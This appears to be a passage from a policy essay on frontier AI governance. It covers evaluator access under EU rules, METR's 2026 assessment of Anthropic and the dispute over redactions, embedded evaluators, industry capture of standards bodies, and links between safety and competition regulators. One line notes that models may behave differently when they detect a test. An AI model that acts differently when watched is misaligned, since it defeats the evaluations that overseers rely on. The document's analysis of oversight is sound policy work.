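The EU's rules on external evaluation are in the safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act.

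A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before releasing it, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The signatory can also go ahead without them if it searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment.

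The first exception slightly favours incumbents, because an incumbent can compare a new model with its own previous one, whose details it knows, while a challenger's first model has no predecessor. The exception is sensible for minor updates, though the developer makes the comparison itself and has an interest in the result. The second exception protects a challenger that can't attract evaluators, but it reduces safety somewhat.

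After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. These are good terms, close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but the signatory still selects the evaluators, using criteria it writes and publishes.

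Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators, rather than companies, decide which researchers can study a company's internal data. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, explain how they will keep the data secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data.

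The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the researcher's need, and the regulator decides. This process would suit frontier AI well, because most disputes about trade secrets are about how a researcher sees the information, and viewing it in a supervised room or getting a summary table will often be enough.

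The procedure for requesting non-public data under the EU's Digital Services Act opened only in October 2025, nearly two years after the rest of the act began to apply in full. Regulators can take 80 working days over an application, by which time an AI model could easily be out of date. The first results came from a simpler clause of Article 40, which gives researchers access to data already public on a platform. The Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had made applications too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstruction of researchers. An AI law would need shorter deadlines, and regulators would have to enforce the right of access for it to have much effect.

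### METR's assessment of Anthropic

No frontier AI law yet provides as much access to a developer's internal records as Anthropic gave METR in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, starting on 12 August, and included about fifteen interviews. This staffing amounts to roughly half a year of one person's time.

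METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and staff surveys. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the benchmark estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other laboratories' models. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this figure was more a judgement than a measurement.

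METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion document, most clearly shows the value of seeing internal records, because nobody could have reached its findings by testing the public product. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

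Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR used its right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still have to take the central conclusion largely on trust. METR (2025) had judged an earlier set of Anthropic's redactions justified on balance, but this time, as Brinsa points out, METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it.

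The dispute soon reached Parliament. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the House of Commons committee the unredacted report, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted the case against publishing the redacted material but not against showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

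Byrne had the stronger argument. Anthropic's reason for redacting the evidence justifies withholding it from rivals, but not from a parliamentary committee. The company might reasonably worry that a committee would leak it, but that risk calls for secure reading arrangements rather than redaction.

### Embedded evaluators

METR's assessment ran for a fixed period. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how the company divides its computing power.

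Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR as the first team with this access. The company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Several evaluators are better than one because they have different skills and different conflicts of interest, and a developer can't easily pressure all of them.

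The terms for METR are more generous than those of the November assessment, in which Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. If these terms had applied to the November assessment, Anthropic would have had to justify each redaction under one of the agreed categories. It might have been able to do so for some of the evidence, but it could not have redacted material just because it might help competitors.

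Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The criticism about independence is partly fair, but METR's record doesn't suggest that it is timid. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The criticism about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners answer to the government and the bank can't remove them.

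When access is voluntary, each company also decides what it includes. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of employee-level access. A statute could settle such arguments by listing the records and systems that evaluators must be able to see. It should also stop a developer from ending an evaluator's access without the regulator's consent.

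### Who chooses the researchers, and who pays them

The amount of vetting should depend on the level of access. Somebody testing a public chatbot doesn't need anyone's approval, and under a safe harbour, their good faith can be assessed only if there is a dispute. Researchers who want a model without safeguards must be vetted first, because such a model could help a terrorist.

If developers vet the researchers, they can reject their critics and cite security as the reason. A regulator should do the vetting instead, using published criteria, as under Article 40. The developer should be able to object to a particular applicant, such as someone about to join a competitor, but it should have to give its reasons, and the regulator should decide. The criteria should also allow independent researchers and small nonprofits to qualify, because many of the people who know how to do this work are outside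 large universities.

Large tests can cost more than many university groups can afford. A study that gives a model 1,000 long tasks, each using 2 million tokens, would cost $20,000 at a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, which is a small expense for an incumbent. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens.

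Free tokens create a much smaller conflict of interest than a fee, but an evaluator that relies on them still has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. The law could require each large developer to set aside a fixed amount of free use and let the regulator allocate it. Embedded evaluators also need salaries for months or years, and the pooled fund suggested earlier for auditors would also work for them. Some could then do their analysis on public computing resources, which would make them even less dependent on developers.

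### Protecting secrets without hiding the evidence

Developers object that deep access threatens security and trade secrets. The security objection is most serious for model weights, because nobody can recover stolen copies and every additional person with access is another target for thieves. Access to a version of the model without safeguards is dangerous for similar reasons, even if the researcher can only send it questions.

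Most research doesn't require the developer to hand over the weights, though. Researchers can run their experiments on the developer's own machines, with every action logged, and take away only the results. Anthropic applies the same principle by providing METR with company laptops. Some danger remains because evaluators keep notes and drafts on their own systems. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March 2026, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information was lost, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

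Trade secrets are a different problem because people can leak them from memory. METR plans to assess AI companies one by one and combine the results to describe the whole industry. Nobody inside a single company could do this useful work, but METR's staff will learn things about each developer that its competitors would want to know. The share sales and separate teams suggested for auditors would help here too, and the law could also make evaluators wait a year before joining a competitor. The wait will deter some good people, so the fund should pay evaluators during it.

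A research interface carries its own commercial risk because a model's written reasoning is excellent training material, which a rival could use for distillation. Vetted researchers should therefore agree not to train models on what they collect, except as part of the approved study. A dishonest researcher might still break this agreement, but they would lose access, and no safe harbour would protect them from a lawsuit.

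The difficult cases are those in which the evidence is the secret, as it apparently was at Anthropic. Forcing the company to publish would give its methods to competitors that had not paid to develop them. It might also speed up the whole industry, which most safety advocates do not want. But letting a developer withhold anything that might help a rival protects its lead, and that exemption would cover a very large share of what evaluators find inside a frontier laboratory.

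A drafter can get most of the benefit of both positions by requiring that the regulator receive the full report while allowing redactions in the public version. The developer could propose redactions, with a reason for each, and an official or independent panel would decide which to accept. A second qualified evaluator could check the redacted evidence in confidence, so the public wouldn't have to rely on one organisation's judgement.

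Redactions should also expire. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a secret that doubles efficiency is worth less than five months of ordinary progress. After two years it would have lost most of its commercial value, but historians, regulators and challengers could still learn a lot from it. Customer data and instructions for building weapons don't age this way, so they would stay secret.

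### What to ask of challengers

A safe harbour and an address for reporting flaws cost a developer almost nothing, so both can apply to every frontier developer from the start. Small firms may gain the most from them, because outside researchers will find problems that those firms don't have the staff to look for.

Embedding evaluators in a company places a proportionally heavier burden on smaller developers. If six evaluators take up the equivalent of three employees' time with meetings and data requests, that is 0.06% of the workforce at an incumbent with 5,000 staff and 5% at a challenger with 60. The law should therefore require continuous access only at the largest developers, with size preferably measured by AI spending. For a smaller developer, a short visit before a major release would be enough, unless the regulator has evidence of a particular danger.

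Between these two, a challenger could offer a research interface and, for vetted researchers, a version without safeguards. It might meet this duty through a shared platform that the regulator runs, so that it wouldn't have to build its own secure system. A developer that publishes a model's weights should count as having met the duty for that model, because researchers can download it, study it and remove its safeguards without asking. Published weights don't give researchers access to the developer's internal records, so a developer large enough to be subject to embedded evaluators should have to admit them even if it publishes its weights.

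## Limiting large firms' control over standards and codes of practice

Auditors and outside evaluators need a detailed description of good practice to judge a developer against, and statutes rarely contain one. A law may require developers to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but it won't specify how many attempts a tester should make or what result is too dangerous. A standards body or drafting group usually supplies these details. Large developers can send more people to these groups than anyone else can, and those people often know the most about frontier models.

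### How a technical standard gains legal force

The EU has the most formal system. Since 1985, its product laws have set general requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which private European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it checks each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

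Suppose a law requires "adequate" testing for dangerous abilities, and a standard defines this as 200 hours of work by specialists. An incumbent that already does 200 hours doesn't need to change anything, but a challenger that relies on automated tests must either pay for the 200 hours or persuade the regulator that its own method is just as good. Although the standard is voluntary, a small company may not be able to afford to make that case.

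CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021. It is responsible for the AI Act's harmonised standards, which cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in education or the workplace, rather than frontier models. The Commission had not approved any of these standards by February 2026, but JTC 21 is still the best-documented case of private bodies writing AI rules with legal effect. The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so frontier developers may face the same process later.

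Until then, those developers can rely on the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*, thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved it in August 2025. The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. But a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies, so the code's wording affects non-signatories too.

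US laws refer to standards more loosely. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, and the FRONTIER Act similarly refers to "widely-accepted" approaches. Neither creates a presumption of conformity. However, an auditor or judge deciding whether a developer acted reasonably will probably look at what the leading companies do, and those companies can change what counts as reasonable just by publishing their own methods.

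| Text | Who writes it | Who approves it | Effect of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standard | JTC 21 | National standards bodies, then the Commission | Presumption of conformity |
| EU Code of Practice | 13 independent experts, after consultation | Commission and AI Board | A recognised way to show compliance, but not conclusive |
| Industry practice under US laws | Mostly the leading developers | Nobody | Helps a developer defend its safety framework |
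| White House standards framework | Federal officials, with comments from frontier developers | Federal government | None in law, because it is voluntary |

The White House framework comes from a June 2026 executive order on advanced AI. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) collects press reports on how officials have drafted it. By 1 July the White House was in "advanced talks" with frontier developers about voluntary safety and security standards for new models. On 27 July, The Information reported that officials had shared a draft with those developers and were receiving comments. No public draft had appeared by the end of the month.

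Officials had good reason to ask frontier developers whether the draft was workable. But a challenger outside that group couldn't start preparing for the draft's tests or object to any that didn't suit its model. The framework is voluntary, but once the leading companies follow it, it could easily become the industry practice that the state laws refer to.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would make this kind of cooperation permanent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate models before release, using methods it develops with the companies it is evaluating. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this a design choice, since the government could obtain the model access and staff to develop the methods itself, though more slowly. Khan also warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the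 most technically capable party. US administrative law offers some protection when an agency makes binding rules, because the agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons for its decision, but the blueprint leaves that process out.

### What the evidence of influence shows

Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied capture in US AI policy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, mainly with US experts from government, universities and think tanks. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

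In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which questions officials consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of the information that reaches policymakers in 9. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy. They were more worried that companies would obtain weak rules, or none, than that incumbents would obtain strict rules to keep out challengers.

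The study shows what well-informed people had noticed, which is useful because much lobbying is private. It can't show how much any channel changed a law, and the list may have prompted some answers. It also predates every existing US frontier AI law. Still, it suggests that safety advocates have as much reason as challengers to want limits on industry's control of standards.

In Europe, most of the evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. For its report *Bias baked in* (2025), the group searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who said they belonged to JTC 21 or whom others described as members. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

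The group had to count this way because CEN and CENELEC don't publish a membership list. It acknowledges that it couldn't confirm everyone's membership. It also acknowledges that the Commission put the committee's total membership at more than 200, so the count missed at least a quarter of the members. People who list their committee work on LinkedIn may also differ from those who don't.

The European Commission, however, has cited a 2025 survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Corporate employees were only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, so the survey could have found a non-corporate majority even there if it counted consultants as independents. Nobody outside the committee can check this, because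 the survey results are on a private platform.

Neither figure measures incumbents' power well. Corporations of every size count as industry, and more than half of the corporate members whom Corporate Europe Observatory found were European. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google had about 11 current employees among the 143, or 8%. The claim that they dominate therefore depends on the group's interviews, many of which were anonymous. One expert recalled that people from seven countries expressed very similar views and all turned out to have the same line manager. A member of one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five do any writing. If that is typical, a company with two or three full-time specialists can have far more influence than its share of the membership suggests.

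The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is better evidence because both sides describe it. An expert who sat on the European and international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt the standard, which a Microsoft employee had edited. The Commission rejected it as unsuitable, partly because it covers risks to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission's review can therefore stop a weak standard, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year while smaller companies waited for the result to learn how to comply.

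The European Commission (2025) told the group that its officials were following JTC 21 much more closely than usual. It also defended industry's large role, saying that the work is highly technical and companies are the main users of the standards. Companies make a similar case. An Oracle executive wrote that the firm was proud to be at the forefront of AI standardisation and would help make standards trustworthy and accessible.

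*Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, argues that large technology companies used their access to weaken the Code of Practice's rules for advanced AI. According to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, the report found that the companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among them. Model providers had dedicated workshops with the experts who led the drafting, which other stakeholders did not attend. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in the opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, add that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access again near the end of the process.

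There is good evidence of unequal access, but less clear evidence that it weakened the code. Meta refused to sign the final version, complaining that it went well beyond the AI Act, and the code's terms on access for external evaluators are fairly demanding. Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver, who led two of the working groups, argued that the first draft would make providers reduce risks that they are "uniquely placed to address". To measure the companies' influence, a researcher would need each draft and the comments that preceded it.

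Part of the inequality came from the AI Act itself, which lets the Commission invite model providers to take part in drawing up codes of practice, while civil society and academics may only "support the process". Legislators can avoid this by giving every group the same standing.

### Counting votes and choosing chairs

A cap on votes needs careful drafting if it is to limit large firms. On JTC 21, national standards bodies hold the formal votes, not companies. Corporate Europe Observatory explains that a multinational can join the national body in each country where it has an office. It can also reportedly pay consultants to attend where it has none. A rule of one vote per company in each country would therefore leave a multinational with many votes.

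The cap should count a corporate group and its paid consultants as one participant across all countries. For example, if 7 of a working group's 20 active members represent the same company, that company has 35% of the voices. Counting them as one would leave 14 participants and reduce the company's share to about 7%. The working group would lose little expertise, because the company could still send a biologist to one meeting and a security engineer to another.

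Most drafting happens by consensus, though, and a cap on votes doesn't affect who writes the first version. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who has taken part in drafting standards, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can use it to shape the draft everyone else works from. The law could therefore bar employees of large developers from chairing a group or editing a text that sets their employer's duties. Employees of other companies could still chair and edit, and large developers could still submit proposals.

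This would lose some willing and able people, because editing a standard takes months and employers rarely pay for it unless they have an interest in the result. But other chairs exist. The European Commission notes that Small Business Standards, an EU-funded body that represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

### Paying for other people to take part

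The EU already funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standard-setting. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year on average. Small Business Standards gets €1.65 million of this and the trade union confederation €366,000. The total would pay for about 30 specialists at €140,000 each, and those specialists would have to cover every product with European standards, from toys to batteries. The Commission says the money mostly covers the organisations' costs of taking part. Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees found it insufficient. The four organisations also have no votes.

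In December 2026, Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) called for stronger representation of small and medium-sized companies in the EU's planned reform of standard-setting.

A group that represents small businesses in general won't necessarily know what a challenger with a model trained using 10^26 operations needs, so a frontier AI law needs different seats. It could reserve at least two for developers below its large tier, two for academics and two for civil society, and pay these members for their time as well as their travel. Six seats at €200,000 a year each, including technical help, would cost €1.2 million a year. Large developers could pay for them through a pooled fund like the one suggested for auditors.

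Reserved seats don't guarantee independence. A challenger may depend on an incumbent for chips or investment, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about industry's influence on academics. Anyone in a funded seat should disclose such ties. Some people in these seats will also know less than the companies' specialists at first, which slows the work.

### Publishing drafts and contacts

Outsiders see very little of JTC 21's work before a draft goes out for public comment. CEN and CENELEC don't release working documents, and their code of conduct says that participants who use what they learned at a meeting must not reveal who else attended or those people's employers. The Commission told the Ombudsman that even it can see only which national body appointed each expert.

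Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman noted that the EU's top court has required public access to finished standards but hasn't decided whether the public may also see minutes and lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, recorded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she encouraged it to push the standards bodies to be more open.

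The Commission argues that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose internal rules are their own affair. That may well be right under current law, but a legislature can make openness the price of legal force. It could refuse the presumption of conformity to any standard unless the body that wrote it had published:

- every participant's employer and, for consultants, their clients
- each full draft, with time for comments
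- a log of the changes that participants requested, with their names and the editors' answers

Similar rules should apply when officials draft standards. If they show a draft to any developer, they should publish it the same day and log their meetings about it. Under such a rule, challengers would have seen the White House framework in July, when the frontier laboratories did.

Publication will make some participants less candid. An engineer may not admit in public that a common test doesn't work, especially if their employer uses it. Some drafts will contain details of weapons tests, so a few parts must stay confidential, but vetted challengers and academics should have access to them. Publication also has a financial cost, because CEN and CENELEC's members sell the finished standards. The Commission says that releasing the preparatory work would harm the two bodies' commercial interests.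 If the public needs these texts to understand the law, the government should pay for them.

Even an incomplete log would let a challenger see which sentence changed, who asked for the change and why, which is much more useful than a general suspicion that someone lobbied. The log would miss some coordination, because companies can agree on a position privately and have one of them present it.

### Managing conflicts of interest

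The European Commission bars people with conflicts of interest from the expert groups that help it prepare policy. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted similar rules for the standards committee JTC 21. The Commission objected that such rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

That is a strong objection, especially for frontier models, because the developers' staff know things that published research doesn't contain, such as which safeguards fail after further training or how a model behaves when it detects a test. A committee without this knowledge could easily write a standard that is expensive and useless. For instance, it might require thousands of test questions that every model learns to pass, and challengers would have to pay for them too.

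The law can keep most of large developers' expertise without letting them approve standards. They could submit evidence, answer questions and criticise drafts, but people with no financial interest in a developer would make the final decision and have to answer serious objections in writing. Before approval, the committee should also try the draft on a challenger's model and on one with published weights, to catch tests that work only on the incumbents' systems.

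Some knowledge would still be lost, because companies will share less information if they can't control how the committee uses it, and written answers are less useful than discussion with a good engineer. Suitable decision-makers are also scarce. Requiring them to have left the industry at least a year earlier would be reasonable, but requiring five years might leave nobody who understands current models.

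Consultants need stricter treatment because their interests are harder to see. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the same two campaign groups complained that consultancies the Commission hired to support the code's drafting had conflicts of interest. The Commission avoided a similar problem with JTC 21. EY, the consultancy it had previously hired to assess draft standards, has people on the committee, so the Commission is using its own staff to assess the AI standards. Anyone the government pays to help draft or assess a standard should have no large developer as a client.

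### Letting the government write the rules

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if a standards body refuses its request, misses the deadline or delivers an inadequate standard. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as they would by following a standard. The article covers general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems.

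The Commission's power to write common specifications is useful even if it never uses it. A company that prefers vague rules has much less to gain from a deadlocked committee if officials will write the rules once the deadline passes. This works only if companies believe the Commission will act. In February 2026, with the high-risk standards already late, the Commission said it was not planning to write common specifications and might issue guidance instead. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

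*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warns that using common specifications more widely before the EU has reformed its standards system could create fragmentation and uncertainty. It also notes unresolved copyright problems. The officials who write these specifications may know less than the committee they replace, and companies can lobby them too. But officials answer to elected politicians and have to follow public procedures.

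In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation that would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can use common specifications. The proposal aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, and expects open-source communities to benefit. The consumer body ANEC supports timely standards but insists that speed must not weaken inclusiveness (CEN-CENELEC, *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*). ANEC also wants a permanent team in the Commission to assess standards.

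A permanent team would make the fallback more credible. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts, so checking standards doesn't take a large staff. Writing them would take more people and, for frontier models, the ability to run tests. In the United States, CAISI would be the natural place for this work, but Lau and colleagues report that its director left in July after three months. It would need steadier leadership and the investment King wants before anyone took its deadlines seriously.

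### Setting expiry dates

A standard will reflect the methods that leading developers used when it was written, no matter who writes it. An expiry date means that the drafters have to justify the standard again, and it gives a challenger with a better method a scheduled chance to replace it. Without an expiry date, the challenger has to persuade a committee to reopen a text that suits most of its members.

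How soon a code or standard should expire depends on how long it takes to draft. The Code of Practice took about ten months, so it could expire every two years. A harmonised standard that takes four years to draft would need longer, and even if it lasted five years, the committee would have to start work on its replacement after one.

Frequent renewal favors incumbents, because they can afford to attend every review and challengers may not. If the committee misses the deadline for replacing an expiring standard, small firms would also lose their presumption of conformity while their legal duties continued. The law could let companies that already follow the old standard rely on it for another year, unless the regulator finds it unsafe. Large developers shouldn't get this extension, or they would have a reason to delay the replacement.

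## Dividing powers between safety regulators and competition authorities

A safety regulator learns a lot about the AI market from its ordinary work. Developers send it incident reports, and it can find out what audits cost and who owns each company. But it usually has no duty to protect competition, so an official who notices that no auditor will work for challengers has little reason to act. A competition authority has that duty but rarely has the technical evidence. If an incumbent cuts off a start-up's access to its model and gives safety as the reason, competition officials need someone who can tell whether that is true.

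Legislators can connect the two bodies in several ways, which this table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Link | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reporting | The safety regulator passes on relevant information once a year | Often too late to help |
| Information-sharing gateway | Each body may give the other confidential information | Nobody has to use it |
| Duty to consult | The safety regulator must seek advice before making a rule | It can ignore the advice |
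| Joint team | Staff from both bodies work on the same cases | Takes scarce technical staff from other work |
| Single agency | One body has both duties | One duty can lose out to the other without anyone outside noticing |

### How far the EU's reporting duty reaches

Under Article 74(2) of the EU's AI Act, national market surveillance authorities must tell the European Commission and national competition authorities each year about anything they find that may be relevant to competition law. Market surveillance authorities police AI products in each member state, and for high-risk systems they can obtain documents, training data and sometimes source code. Competition authorities can normally demand such material only when investigating a suspected breach, so the reports could alert them to problems they had no reason to look for.

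The duty hardly applies to frontier models, though, because only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). A 2026 amendment also put the AI Office in sole charge of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (European Commission, *Article 75*). National authorities are therefore not in charge of OpenAI's models or ChatGPT.

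A national authority may learn something about a frontier model when it investigates another company's product. Suppose a start-up sells recruitment software that runs on an incumbent's model, and the incumbent refuses to give it the documents it needs to comply with the law. The national authority can ask the AI Office for the missing information, and would have to report the refusal if it seemed relevant to competition. But only the AI Office supervises the incumbent's own recruitment product, so if the incumbent provides the same documents for that product, neither body sees how it treats both products.

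The Commission also enforces EU competition law, but through a different department, and neither article requires the AI Office to share information with that department. Extending the reporting duty to the AI Office would be a simple fix. The office would need more staff to carry out that duty well, since *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its unit for the riskiest models as small.

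Some member states could go further by appointing a competition authority as their AI regulator, which the law allows according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act*. Many have been slow to appoint any regulator. Marcelin found that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list had contact points for only 8 of the 27 countries.

### The UK's voluntary forum

Britain relies on voluntary cooperation through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which dates from July 2020 and has no statutory basis. The forum brings together the Competition and Markets Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom, the data protection regulator and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA was at first an observer and became a full member in April 2021, according to the FCA's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*.

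Its most practical work on AI was a year-long trial of a hub that gave companies free, informal advice, mainly on products that concerned at least two of the regulators. Whittaker's *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI* reports that the hub received 30 applications, gave 9 organisations a full answer and 11 a partial one, and published 8 anonymous case studies. The numbers are small, but the service probably saved some start-ups from having to approach several regulators separately.

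The forum also published a paper on AI agents in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here*, the paper doesn't set policy, but the four regulators agreed in it that existing UK law applies to agents.

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum does useful work, but it doesn't review how frontier safety rules affect competition. The AI Security Institute isn't a member. If it joined, the Competition and Markets Authority could ask the people who test the models whether a company's safety argument makes sense. Even then, members could ignore one another's advice, because cooperation is voluntary.

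### Ownership registers and confidential files

Competition authorities particularly need to know who owns AI developers. The Department of Justice's *Promoting Competition in AI* summarises a 2024 workshop where Karen Croxson of the CMA said her team had identified over 90 connected investments involving the biggest technology firms. She added that such deals can be opaque and need active monitoring.

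New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, both require privately held large developers to name everyone who owns at least 5%. The House bill also covers anyone who owned that much in the previous five years. The developer must update the list every year, or sooner if the information materially changes. Including former owners is valuable because an incumbent may sell its shares but keep the commercial arrangements that came with them.

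For a listed developer, the bill requires only the names of owners with at least 50%. If a cloud company owned 30% of a listed developer and 12% of a private one, the register would show only the smaller stake. This gap is minor because US securities law already requires public disclosure of most stakes above 5% in listed companies. Contracts are a bigger problem. A cloud company could supply all of a challenger's chips, take part of its revenue and have the exclusive right to resell its models without owning any shares in it. The register should include such agreements.

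The FRONTIER Act doesn't tell the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to send the register to antitrust enforcers, but other provisions could give some of them other information. The Attorney General, whose department includes the Antitrust Division, can request unredacted copies of IVO assessments. State attorneys general, who also enforce antitrust law, can opt in to receive incident reports. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no such rights, and the Under Secretary must restrict incident reports to "personnel with a specific need to know".

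If the safety regulator can share information widely with competition authorities, safety reporting could get worse. A developer that expects those authorities to see its incident reports will word them more cautiously and may leave things out. The law could let the safety regulator share ownership details, contracts and audit costs freely, but incident reports only when a competition authority needs them to check a specific safety claim.

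### Reviewing a rule before it takes effect

Reports and gateways mostly help after a rule has harmed competition. A duty to consult lets the competition authority suggest improvements before the rule is final. Under the House bill, the Under Secretary must publish proposed regulations for comment, so the FTC could comment like anyone else, but the Under Secretary doesn't have to seek its advice.

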